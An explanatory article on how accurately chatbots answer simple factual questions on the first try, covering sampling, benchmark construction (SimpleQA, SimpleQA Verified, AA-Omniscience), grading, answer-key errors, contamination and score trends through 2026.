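# Do chatbots answer simple factual questions correctly on the first attempt?

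## What does it mean for a chatbot to get a simple fact right on the first attempt?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each uses a large language model, which is a very large set of numbers that a company has adjusted using a vast amount of text so that a computer can use them to predict how a passage continues. Much of what people ask chatbots to do is hard to mark right or wrong, but anyone can check the answer to a short factual question, such as what year a treaty took effect or who directed a film. A chatbot's first-attempt accuracy is the share of such questions that it answers correctly in its first reply in a fresh conversation, before the user has tried again, given a hint or challenged the answer.

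The share of simple factual questions that a chatbot answers correctly on the first attempt is hard to measure. The same chatbot may give the right year for an event in one conversation and a wrong one in the next, and two people who both use "ChatGPT" may be using different models.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to *Lec 10*, notes for a Columbia University course on language processing, the model uses the question and what it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the reply and runs the model again, until it picks a special end marker or reaches a length limit. This random selection is called sampling. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates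 the need for it with an unfinished sentence about a woman who, instead of turning left, turned somewhere else. "Right", "around" and "back" would all fit, so the reply depends partly on chance, and the same question can get different answers.

The draw matters more with facts. Suppose a user asks on what date an album went gold, and the correct answer is October 23, 2018. If the model gives "October" a probability of 80%, "23" a probability of 50% after "October", and "2018" a probability of nearly 100% after that, the chance of that exact reply is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Other wordings of the same date add a little to the probability of a correct answer, which is the sum of the probabilities of every reply a marker would accept.

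Developers can use a setting called temperature to control how strongly the draw favors the likeliest tokens. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives an example with five candidate tokens at 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the top token to about 73% without changing the order. This adds no knowledge, so if the top candidate is a wrong year, the chatbot gives that wrong year more consistently. At the lowest setting, the software always picks the likeliest token, and repeating a question should produce the same answer, though small numerical differences in large commercial systems can still change it.

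A question therefore has a probability of being answered correctly rather than a fixed result. Each answer from a fresh conversation is one run. Researchers who want to know about a particular question, and not only the average across questions, need many runs. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the OpenAI paper behind the SimpleQA benchmark, asked models the same question 100 times and found that answers that came up more often were also more often right. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, collected eight responses per question and scored the question by the share that were correct among those they could mark, so three right and one wrong gave 0.75. They used several responses because a single unlucky one can make a fact look unknown.

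The first attempt has to come in a new conversation because the model's answer depends on everything already in the conversation. If a user replies "Are you sure?", the input has changed, and the second answer comes from a different probability distribution. Many current models write hidden intermediate text before they reply, and may try and reject several answers there. This text is part of the first attempt, which ends with the first answer that reaches the user.

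### Right once, right sometimes, right every time

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the score on each question into a mean, which belongs to the question, and random noise around it. When an answer earns 1 or 0, the mean is simply the probability of a correct answer. If that probability is p₁ for the first question, p₂ for the second and so on, first-attempt accuracy over n questions is

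(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

Nobody observes the p's directly, but running each question once still gives a fair estimate of their average, because the noise has a mean of zero and tends to cancel out over many questions. Declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", counts as not correct.

The formula also shows that accuracy depends on the set of questions. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool, and the score as an estimate for that pool. The same chatbot would score very differently on capital cities than on award winners from engineering societies, so a percentage is close to meaningless without a description of the questions.

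Two other quantities are easy to confuse with first-attempt accuracy. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, defines both. One is the chance of being right at least once in k runs, which researchers write as pass@k. The other is the chance of being right in all k runs, or pass^k. For a single question with probability p and independent runs, they come to

right at least once: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

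right every time: pᵏ

and with k = 1 both reduce to p. Take a question that a chatbot answers correctly 70% of the time. The chance that five runs all fail is 0.3⁵, about 0.2%, so at least one of the five is right 99.8% of the time. The chance that all five are right is 0.7⁵, about 17%. Depending on the measure, then, someone could describe the same chatbot on the same question as right 70%, 99.8% or 17% of the time, and each figure would be true.

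| Chance of a correct answer in one run | Right at least once in five | Right in all five |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 95% |

In the bottom row, even a chatbot that is right 99 times in 100 gets at least one of five runs wrong about 5% of the time.

Average accuracy over a set of questions doesn't show how the chance of a correct answer varies from question to question. If chatbot A has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, and chatbot B always gets the same 70% of questions right and the rest wrong, both have a first-attempt accuracy of 70%. Over five runs, A is right at least once on 99.8% of the questions and right every time on 17%, while both figures are 70% for B. Asking again is a useful check on A's answers but not on B's, because B repeats the same errors.

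Scoring models on whether they are right at least once in several tries can reverse their ranking. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives the example of one model whose chances of solving three problems are 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and another whose chances are 5%, 10% and 25%. On the first try, they average about 53% and 13%. Over twenty tries, the second model's average chance of at least one success is roughly 84%, against 67% for the first, because it has at least a 5% chance per try on every problem.

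Programmers have good reason to care whether any of several attempts succeeds, because they can test each candidate program and keep one that works. Researchers who study training use this measure too. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), for example, samples eight responses per question to check whether any contains a correct line of reasoning. Someone who asks a chatbot for a date has no such test. If only one of five answers is correct, they still have to look the date up to know which, so the chatbot has been of little help. For simple facts, the first-attempt figure is therefore the one that matches ordinary use, and the every-time figure matters to anyone who builds a service on the answers.

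The gap between the measures is large, at least on harder work. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), the model GLM-5.3-Flash made three attempts at each of 48 data-analysis tasks. It succeeded at least once on 54% of them and all three times on 31%. The tasks were long and each involved several decisions, so this result is not a reliable guide to the size of the gap on one-line questions.

### The model and the product

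The probability p usually depends on more than the model. Users interact with a product that combines a model with standing instructions (the system prompt), a search engine, other tools, and often routing that sends different requests to different models. Changing any of these can change p even if the product's name stays the same.

The name "ChatGPT" can refer to several different models. 9to5Mac reported that ChatGPT began choosing between an immediate answer and slower reasoning, depending on the request, when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had followed by that December. In September 2026, Notebookcheck reported that Plus subscribers could use the new GPT-6 Astra in two parts of ChatGPT, Work and Codex, but that the best model in the ordinary chat window was still GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, a help page for organisations, warns that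 the model behind the "Instant" option can change as newer ones come out. A screenshot of a wrong answer from "ChatGPT" may therefore not show which model gave it.

TechRadar describes a ChatGPT switch, on by default, that selects the version based on the complexity of the question. TechRadar recommends Instant, the quick option, for questions like the average speed of a jumbo jet. If the switch follows the same rule, short factual questions will tend to go to Instant, even if the user's subscription includes a stronger model.

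To identify exactly what gave an answer, one has to name the model version, meaning the specific release, its size tier and any dated snapshot. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra share a number, but Luna is the cheap, fast tier and Astra is the expensive one. Companies offer programmers snapshots so that a model's behaviour doesn't change while they build on it, but people who use the chat window generally have no such guarantee.

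Reasoning effort is another setting that can differ between two runs of the same version. It guides how much hidden reasoning a model does before it replies. OpenAI lists levels from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every level, and says the reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Effort*, Claude Opus 5 defaults to "high" and Claude Opus 5.5 to "medium", so a tester who compares the two at their defaults is also comparing two effort levels. Lower effort also means fewer calls to tools, which may include web search.

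Evidence suggests that extra effort can help chatbots answer simple questions about less familiar facts. Calderon and colleagues found that the leading models could access 10–20% of the facts in their test only when the models worked through the question first. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which later releases have since replaced, so the exact share may have changed. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* advises users that simple questions do not need extra effort, which is surely right for a question about a capital city.

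The largest difference between products is whether the model answers from memory or with search. A model answering from memory uses no tools, only what it learned in training, which ends at a cutoff date. OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, and lists web search as a separate tool. With search on, the product can fetch web pages for the model to use in its answer. The probability of a correct answer then depends on whether the product searches, what the search returns, and how well the model uses it. Scores from memory and scores with search measure different things, even for the same model version, and should not be compared directly. SimpleQA began as a test of memory, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reported results for the company's models without browsing.

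### What counts as a simple question

A factual question is simple if the question and its answer are short, and the answer is stable over time and can be checked against a source. Simple questions can still be hard. In 2024, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, answered 38.2% of the SimpleQA questions correctly.

Questions must be worded carefully to have only one correct answer. Wei and colleagues rejected "where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct; the writer had to ask which city or which company. A question about a character's partner in a television series had to specify the season, since the partner may change. Wei and colleagues also wanted a web page supporting every answer. These requirements exclude most of what people do with chatbots, such as asking for advice, summaries or explanations, and the paper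 leaves open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones.

"What is the capital of France?" is both simple and easy. The answer appears in so much text that a chatbot assigns nearly all the probability to "Paris", and a correct reply barely distinguishes one chatbot from another.

One SimpleQA question is, in slightly different words, "On what date did Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* go gold?" It is just as simple by the definition, with one fixed answer that anyone can check, but far fewer pages mention it, and a model without search may spread its probability over several plausible dates. Calderon and colleagues measured the effect of obscurity on Gemini 3 Pro, without hidden reasoning. The model could recall 85% of the facts it had stored that came from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages in the study, and 63% of those that came from the least visited fifth.

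Asking who manages a football club that replaced its manager last week fails the test of stability, even though the question is short and has one correct answer today. A model that answers from memory will name the old manager because its training predates the change, so the error doesn't show how well it recalls facts. The question is reasonable for a model that can search, as long as the tester records the date.

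Riddles belong in tests of reasoning, even though people often share them as proof that chatbots get simple things wrong. "A farmer has 17 sheep and all but nine run away. How many are left?" has a short, permanent, checkable answer, nine, but answering it doesn't require recalling a fact. A chatbot that replies "eight" has misread the sentence, and its mistake is no evidence about its knowledge of dates or capitals.

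The line between recalling a fact and working it out is not always sharp. One sample question in Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* is about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, the actress Ellen Terry. The answer is 30 years, and a model can reach it by recalling two birth dates and subtracting, so a wrong answer could come from either the recall or the subtraction.

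## How are the test questions written and the answers marked?

Researchers measure first-attempt accuracy with a benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions with an answer key. They put each question to a model and compare its reply with the key. The result depends on the model, which questions the researchers chose, whether the key is right and how strictly the grader marks. The grader is usually another language model, because marking thousands of replies by hand is slow.

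### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024. It has 4,326 questions, all written by people OpenAI calls AI trainers. According to Wei and colleagues, one trainer wrote each question and provided a link to support the answer. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time. The answer also had to be available by the end of 2023, so that no model would lose points only because its training ended earlier than another's. Trainers could not add "as of 2023" to a question to make a changing answer acceptable.

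The trainer then read four OpenAI models' answers to the question and marked each one. If all four were right, the trainer had to write a different question. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of them with the weaker GPT-3.5, which allowed some easier questions into the test.

Next, OpenAI used ChatGPT to look for questions that broke the rules, for example by not specifying a unit, and sent those back for revision. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and judged whether the question had only one answer and whether that answer would stay the same over time. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed or the second trainer had doubts. It also required the trainers' sources to come from at least two websites. In the finished set, about a third of the answers are dates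 and a quarter are people's names. Wikipedia is a source for roughly 3,500 of the questions.

OpenAI gives a ChatGPT model the question, the correct answer and the reply, and instructs it to mark the reply "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the correct answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply is correct if it contains his name and nothing that contradicts that answer. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names Weghorst but adds, with some doubt, that van Dijk scored too. A reply is "not attempted" if it declines to answer, for example by only suggesting a web search.

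### Why the scores are lower than everyday accuracy

The trainers threw out every SimpleQA question that all four models answered correctly, which removed nearly all the easy ones. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot gets most simple questions wrong.

A question passed the filter if at least one of GPT-4's four replies was wrong, so the filter could let in questions that GPT-4 usually answers correctly. If each reply has a 90% chance of being right, about 34% of such questions would pass (1 − 0.9⁴). If the chance is 99.9%, as it might be for the capital of France, only about 4 in 1,000 would.

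A chatbot can score much lower on a benchmark of obscure questions than it does in everyday use. Suppose that 90% of the factual questions people ask it are easy and it answers 99% of those correctly, while the other 10% are obscure and it answers 40% of those correctly. Its everyday accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 93%, but it scores 40% on a benchmark of only the obscure questions. Nobody can calculate the 93% from the 40% without knowing what mix of questions people ask.

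The memory test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses questions on subjects that many users had shown interest in, and every answer had to be supported by Wikipedia. The researchers then kept only the questions that were still difficult for models, so these scores too should be lower than everyday accuracy.

Such a filter can also be unfair to the models used in it, since it selects questions that those models happened to fail. Wei and colleagues checked for this by testing Anthropic's Claude models, which had played no part in the selection. The Claude models also scored low, so the questions were hard for models in general, not only for GPT-4.

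### What SimpleQA Verified changed

SimpleQA quickly became a standard test, and other researchers began to find faults in it. In *SimpleQA Verified*, a paper from Google, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) criticized the test for wrong answers in its answer key, uneven coverage of topics and a lot of repetition. For example, 119 questions, or 2.7% of the test, ask when a particular Colombian municipality was founded, so a model that had learned those dates could gain almost three percentage points.

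The Google team cut the set to 1,000 questions in steps and recorded how one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored after each. The score in the table is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines accuracy with the share of attempted questions that the model got right.

| After this step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
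| Remove very similar questions | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect websites' limits on AI use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove or correct questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The team made most of the cuts to reduce repetition and improve balance, and these hardly changed the score. The drop from 2,664 to 1,855 questions came from removing those whose source websites use the opt-out controls that AI companies offer to publishers, and had nothing to do with quality. Correcting the answer key and marking numbers more sensibly raised the same model's score by 4.4 points. The team then removed 73 questions that leading models all got right, to leave more room for future models to improve, and the score fell by 2.8 points. A difference of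 two or three points between SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified can therefore come entirely from changes to the test.

The team used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to decide which questions were hard. GPT-4o's F1 was 3.5 points lower on the new test than on the old one, as we would expect if this filtering had selected questions it tends to get wrong. The scores of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 fell by about four points, perhaps because they share gaps with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the Gemini models' scores barely changed, so the filtering can't be the whole explanation.

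Haas and colleagues also rewrote the instructions to the grader. OpenAI had required numbers to match the key to its last significant figure. For a question about how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the key is 2,111,578. The old grader marked a model's answer of 2,111,532 incorrect, though it was off by only 46. The new key allows a margin of about 5% for very large quantities, about 1% for medium ones and none for small counts, where an exact answer is reasonable. A reply that listed several possible answers without choosing one used to be marked incorrect, but now counts as not attempted. If the reply does settle on one answer, the grader judges that one.

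### How Artificial Analysis builds AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses a language model to write the questions for its benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, that produced 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The topics belong to six fields that the company chose for their economic importance, including law, health, business and software engineering.

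The system takes a fact from an authoritative source, such as a product's official documentation, and turns it into a question with a short, exact answer. It then revises or discards unclear questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have many answers, so the system revised it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is a detail about the document, not knowledge of the subject. Artificial Analysis also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was difficult. People review the results but don't write the questions.

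The questions were meant to cover things that only an expert in the field would know. One example in the grading instructions asks which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas case. This is about as far from everyday use as SimpleQA's questions about award winners and album dates, though it requires more specialist knowledge. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British. Jackson and colleagues also warn that questions written by GPT-5 may be worded in a way that suits models from the same family.

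Models answer from memory and are told to say when they don't know. The grader has a fourth mark, "partially correct", for replies that are accurate but not at the right level of detail. If the answer key gives 24.8 as the heating value of a type of coke, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

In October 2026 the company replaced this set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, and 600 that it had published. It also corrected some ambiguous or incorrect questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes to the change of questions rather than to a decline in the models. Scores from before October 2026 therefore can't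 be compared with later ones.

### From marks to scores

Once the grader has marked every reply, there are several ways to turn the marks into one number. Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, d the number of declined answers and N the number of questions. AA-Omniscience also has p partially correct answers; in SimpleQA p is zero. The usual measures are

accuracy = c / N

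accuracy given attempted = c / (c + i)

F1 = 2c / (2c + 2i + d)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

hallucination rate = i / (i + p + d)

F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy given attempted, so it stays closer to the lower of the two. Researchers usually multiply it by 100. The net score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among replies that were not correct.

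Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 38 wrong and declines to answer 2, while Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong and declines to answer 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy given attempted | 60/98 = 61.2% | 50/60 = 83.3% |
| F1 | 120/198 = 60.6 | 100/160 = 62.5 |
| Net score | 60 − 38 = 22 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Hallucination rate | 38/40 = 95% | 10/50 = 20% |

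A leads on accuracy and B leads on every other measure. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts w points, A scores 60 − 38w and B scores 50 − 10w, so A scores higher when w is below about 0.36 and B scores higher when it is above. A is better for someone who will check the answer anyway, since a wrong one does them little harm, and B is better for someone who will act on it without checking.

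The net score sets the penalty, w, at 1. Wei and colleagues suggest choosing a penalty to fit the use, and give 9 as an example. With that penalty, the total is positive only if a model gets at least 90% of its attempts right. None of the models in their 2024 paper reached that level, and neither A nor B would. Jackson and colleagues consider a lower penalty of 0.5. A would then score 41 and B 45, so most of B's lead would disappear.

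Accuracy can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that is unwilling to guess. If B had guessed on the 40 questions it declined and got only 11 right, it would have overtaken A. When only accuracy counts, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. The research group Epoch AI reports plain accuracy for its own runs of the test on its page *SimpleQA Verified*, because accuracy is easy to interpret, and it now instructs every model to guess.

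F1 reduces the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it. Answering one more question instead of declining it adds 1 to the bottom of the F1 formula and, if the chance of being right is q, an average of 2q to the top. Guessing therefore raises F1 whenever q is more than half of the current F1, which for B means any guess with better than a 31% chance. The 50% threshold that Wei and colleagues give is too high for F1. Under the net score, guessing raises the score only above 50%, but a model that declined every question would get 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models tested in 2025.

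The hallucination rate is the easiest of these figures to misread. A's rate of 95% means that when A fails to give the right answer, it almost always gives a wrong one rather than declining. Only 38 of its 100 replies are wrong. A third model with 90 right, 9 wrong and 1 declined would have a hallucination rate of 90%, against B's 20%, even though it gives fewer wrong answers than B does.

### Wrong keys and outdated facts

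All these measures assume that the answer key is right. To check this, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen SimpleQA questions. The grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect, and Wei and colleagues reviewed each one. They found that the grader had made a mistake in 15 cases, and that the trainer had answered only part of the question or misread a source in 13. In the other 28, the problem was in the question or the key, so they estimated the benchmark's error rate at around 3%.

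Some of these questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. For others, reputable sources disagreed on the answer, as they do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. A few questions had two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

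The Google team's work suggests that 3% may be too low. After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, Haas and colleagues compared the sources for the remaining 1,218 questions and dropped 145, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. The 12% isn't a clean estimate of the error rate, since an answer key can be right even if another source disagrees with it. The 1,218 were also not a random sample, because the team had favored questions that models got wrong. Any filter for difficulty tends to keep questions with wrong keys, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong and the question looks hard.

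If 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, this matters little for a model that scores 40% but much more for one that scores near the top of the scale. With search and other tools, models answer almost every question in SimpleQA Verified correctly, according to Haas and colleagues. If a product scores 95% on a test with 3% of its key wrong, more than half of the answers marked wrong could be due to mistakes in the key.

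An answer key can also be correct when written but become outdated. OpenAI's grading instructions include an example that asks how many citations a famous AI paper has, with "120k" as the key, though that number keeps rising. SimpleQA tried to exclude such questions, and FACTS accepts only facts that are fixed or tied to a stated date, such as who was US president in 1995. If a test still includes an outdated key, the grader penalizes a model that gives the current answer and rewards a model that gives the old answer, which is especially unfair to products that search the web.

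### Mistakes by the grader

OpenAI did not study its grader formally, but Wei and colleagues read 300 marked replies, 100 with each mark, and disagreed with only two. In the check with the third trainer, one kind of mistake was more common. The grader rejected 15 correct answers, about 1.6% of the correct answers in that sample if everything it accepted was correct. Like errors in the key, mistakes this rare make up a large part of the recorded failures only when nearly all the answers are right, as they were for the third trainer, where these mistakes accounted for 15 of the 56 failures.

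Haas and colleagues had the old grader mark each reply ten times, then read the replies whose marks varied most to find the ones it was most likely to have trouble with. Difficult replies included those that added information, corrected the question or gave approximate numbers. For example, a model answered that an astronomer classified 180 stars an hour, while the figure in the key was 200. In other cases it was unclear whether the model had declined to answer. Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model replied that the show doesn't specify, although the answer in the key is seven.

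Even careful graders can disagree, partly because their instructions are inconsistent. OpenAI's grading prompt requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure in the answer key, but gives "1.75" as a correct answer for someone who is 1.73 metres tall. AA-Omniscience's prompt has the same example. It also counts "100.2 million" as correct when the key is 100 million, yet marks "28.1 million" only partially correct for being too detailed when the key is 28 million.

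Changing the grader can change the scores even if the models and questions stay the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis switched to GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for AA-Omniscience and two other tests, after finding that it agreed well with human markers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). After the update, which also changed another test in the company's overall index, most models moved by less than a point on the index, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. The effect on AA-Omniscience itself could have been larger than these changes suggest. Its accuracy made up only 8% of the index at the time, so a five-point rise in accuracy would have added just 0.4 points.

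### Questions that leak into training data

OpenAI and Google published all their test questions and answers so that anyone could use the tests. If a model's training text includes a copy of a test, the model may learn the answers from it, which researchers call contamination. Contamination raises the model's score without improving its general knowledge, so the score no longer predicts how well it will answer other obscure questions.

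Epoch AI suspects that this has happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and warns readers about the model's results on SimpleQA Verified. The suspicion is unconfirmed, and outsiders can seldom settle such cases because companies rarely publish their training data and a high score could also come from a model that has learned more.

Testers can look for contamination by comparing a model's results on public questions with its results on similar questions that nobody outside the testing company has seen. This isn't possible with SimpleQA Verified, which has no hidden questions. Artificial Analysis published only a tenth of the original AA-Omniscience, chosen to match the rest in topic and difficulty, and dropped those 600 questions from version 1.1. When it released the new version, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions.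 The correlation was 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. Those models probably had no chance to train on the newly published questions, so the result mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination will be a likely explanation.

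## How often are models right from memory, and do newer versions do better?

The best models now answer about 70% of hard factual questions correctly from memory, compared with about 43% on a similar test in late 2024. But some newer versions have scored lower than older ones, often because they decline more questions. Small models are still far behind large ones.

### SimpleQA scores since 2024

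When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in October 2024, its strongest model on the test, o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly. Wei and colleagues reported 38.2% for GPT-4o and 8.6% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9%, but it declined to answer 35% of the questions, compared with 1% for GPT-4o.

SimpleQA Verified makes progress easier to follow because Haas and colleagues tested models from different years on the same 1,000 questions with the same grader. GPT-4o, from May 2024, got 34.4% right, GPT-4.1, from April 2025, got 39.8%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, got 50.9%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 55.3%.

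A larger jump came with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that it answered 72.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of questions without a correct answer therefore fell by 39%, from 45.5% to 27.9%. The questions had been public for a year, so training on them could explain part of the gain, but probably not most of it. The error rate fell by a similar amount, 35%, on the FACTS memory test, whose questions Google published only after releasing Gemini 3 Pro.

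Gemini 2.5 Pro has two scores here, 55.3% and 54.5%, because Google tested it more than once. Differences this small mean little, because a score near 50% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about three points either way. A different 1,000 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different result.

Public SimpleQA Verified scores for the models of autumn 2026 are hard to find. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's test results, one of the more recent scores is Claude Mythos Preview's 70.2% from April 2026, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's five months earlier. Epoch AI also runs the test, but in August 2026 it began instructing models to guess and retired its older scores, so its new results don't continue the old series.

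### AA-Omniscience from 2025 to 2026

AA-Omniscience is a better guide to the newest models. When Jackson and colleagues introduced it in November 2025, only three of the 36 models they tested had a net score above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones. These were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A year later, the top scores from Artificial Analysis were much higher.

| Measure | November 2025, original questions | November 2026, version 1.1 |
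|---|---|---|
| Highest net score | 4.8 (Claude Opus 4.1) | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Highest accuracy | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Lowest hallucination rate | 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

Artificial Analysis warns that the two columns are not directly comparable because version 1.1 has different questions. Most models score lower on those questions, so the table probably understates the improvement. The new grader introduced in August 2026 tended to raise scores slightly, which has the opposite effect.

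Scores on the original questions have also risen by a large amount. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had a net score of 26, the second highest of 367 entries in a list from Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter that tracks model scores. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newest models reported the equivalent of a net score of 57 for Claude Mythos 5.1 on the public questions.

Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, yet Fable 5.1 has a net score of only 46 on version 1.1. The harder questions in version 1.1 probably account for most of the 11-point gap. The model may also have seen some answers to the original public questions, which had been online since November 2025, because its training data extends to June 2026. Fable 5.1's safeguards also pass some requests to weaker models, which could lower its score.

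### Accuracy and hallucination rate move separately

In the November 2026 figures, leading models behave differently when they lack an answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, which means it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly and declines or partly answers only 10%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 69% (22/32), even though it has the highest accuracy on the list.

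Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If a is its accuracy, then

a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54,

which gives an accuracy of about 59%. It answers only about 5% of the questions wrongly and declines or partly answers the other 37%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is no higher than third place's 46. The same calculation puts its accuracy below 50%.

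Fable 5.1 would suit a user who checks every answer and wants as many correct ones as possible. If a correct answer is worth one point, Carbon is the better choice when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point.

The pattern was similar a year earlier. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of the questions wrongly and had a net score of about −10. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of only 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Its net score was about −6, better than GPT-5's, although it gave less than half as many correct answers.

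Models can therefore improve by answering more questions correctly or by giving fewer wrong answers, and they have done both. Claude Opus 4.1, the 2025 leader, was right on 36% of the questions and wrong on about 31%. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Of the 49 points between their net scores, about 23 come from more correct answers and about 26 from fewer wrong ones, but this split is approximate because the questions changed.

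A low hallucination rate does not indicate how much a model knows. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. On one 2026 version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), but a different model was the most accurate. On another version from that year, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Jackson and colleagues' test, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

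### Large and small models of the same family

Companies usually sell a family of models in several sizes, and the smaller ones are faster and cheaper. On SimpleQA Verified, the differences within a family were larger than most differences between generations. The table shows Haas and colleagues' results as shares of all questions, with wrong answers calculated from the correct and declined shares.

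| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.2% | 32.0% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2% | 73.8% | 16.0% |

GPT-5 Mini got half as many questions right as GPT-4o, which is more than a year older. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got fewer right than GPT-4o. For obscure facts, a large older model can therefore be a better source than a small new one.

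The likely reason is that models store what they learn in their parameters, and small models have fewer of them to hold rare facts. Calderon and colleagues found evidence of this in Google's Gemma 3 models, which anyone can download. The larger models had stored many more of the facts in the test but still failed to recall a substantial share of what they had stored, so size seems to help more with storing facts than with recalling them.

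Jackson and colleagues found the same relationship between size and accuracy among models whose size is public, but larger models did not always have better net scores. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, had a better net score than larger and newer versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because it more often declined to respond when it lacked an answer.

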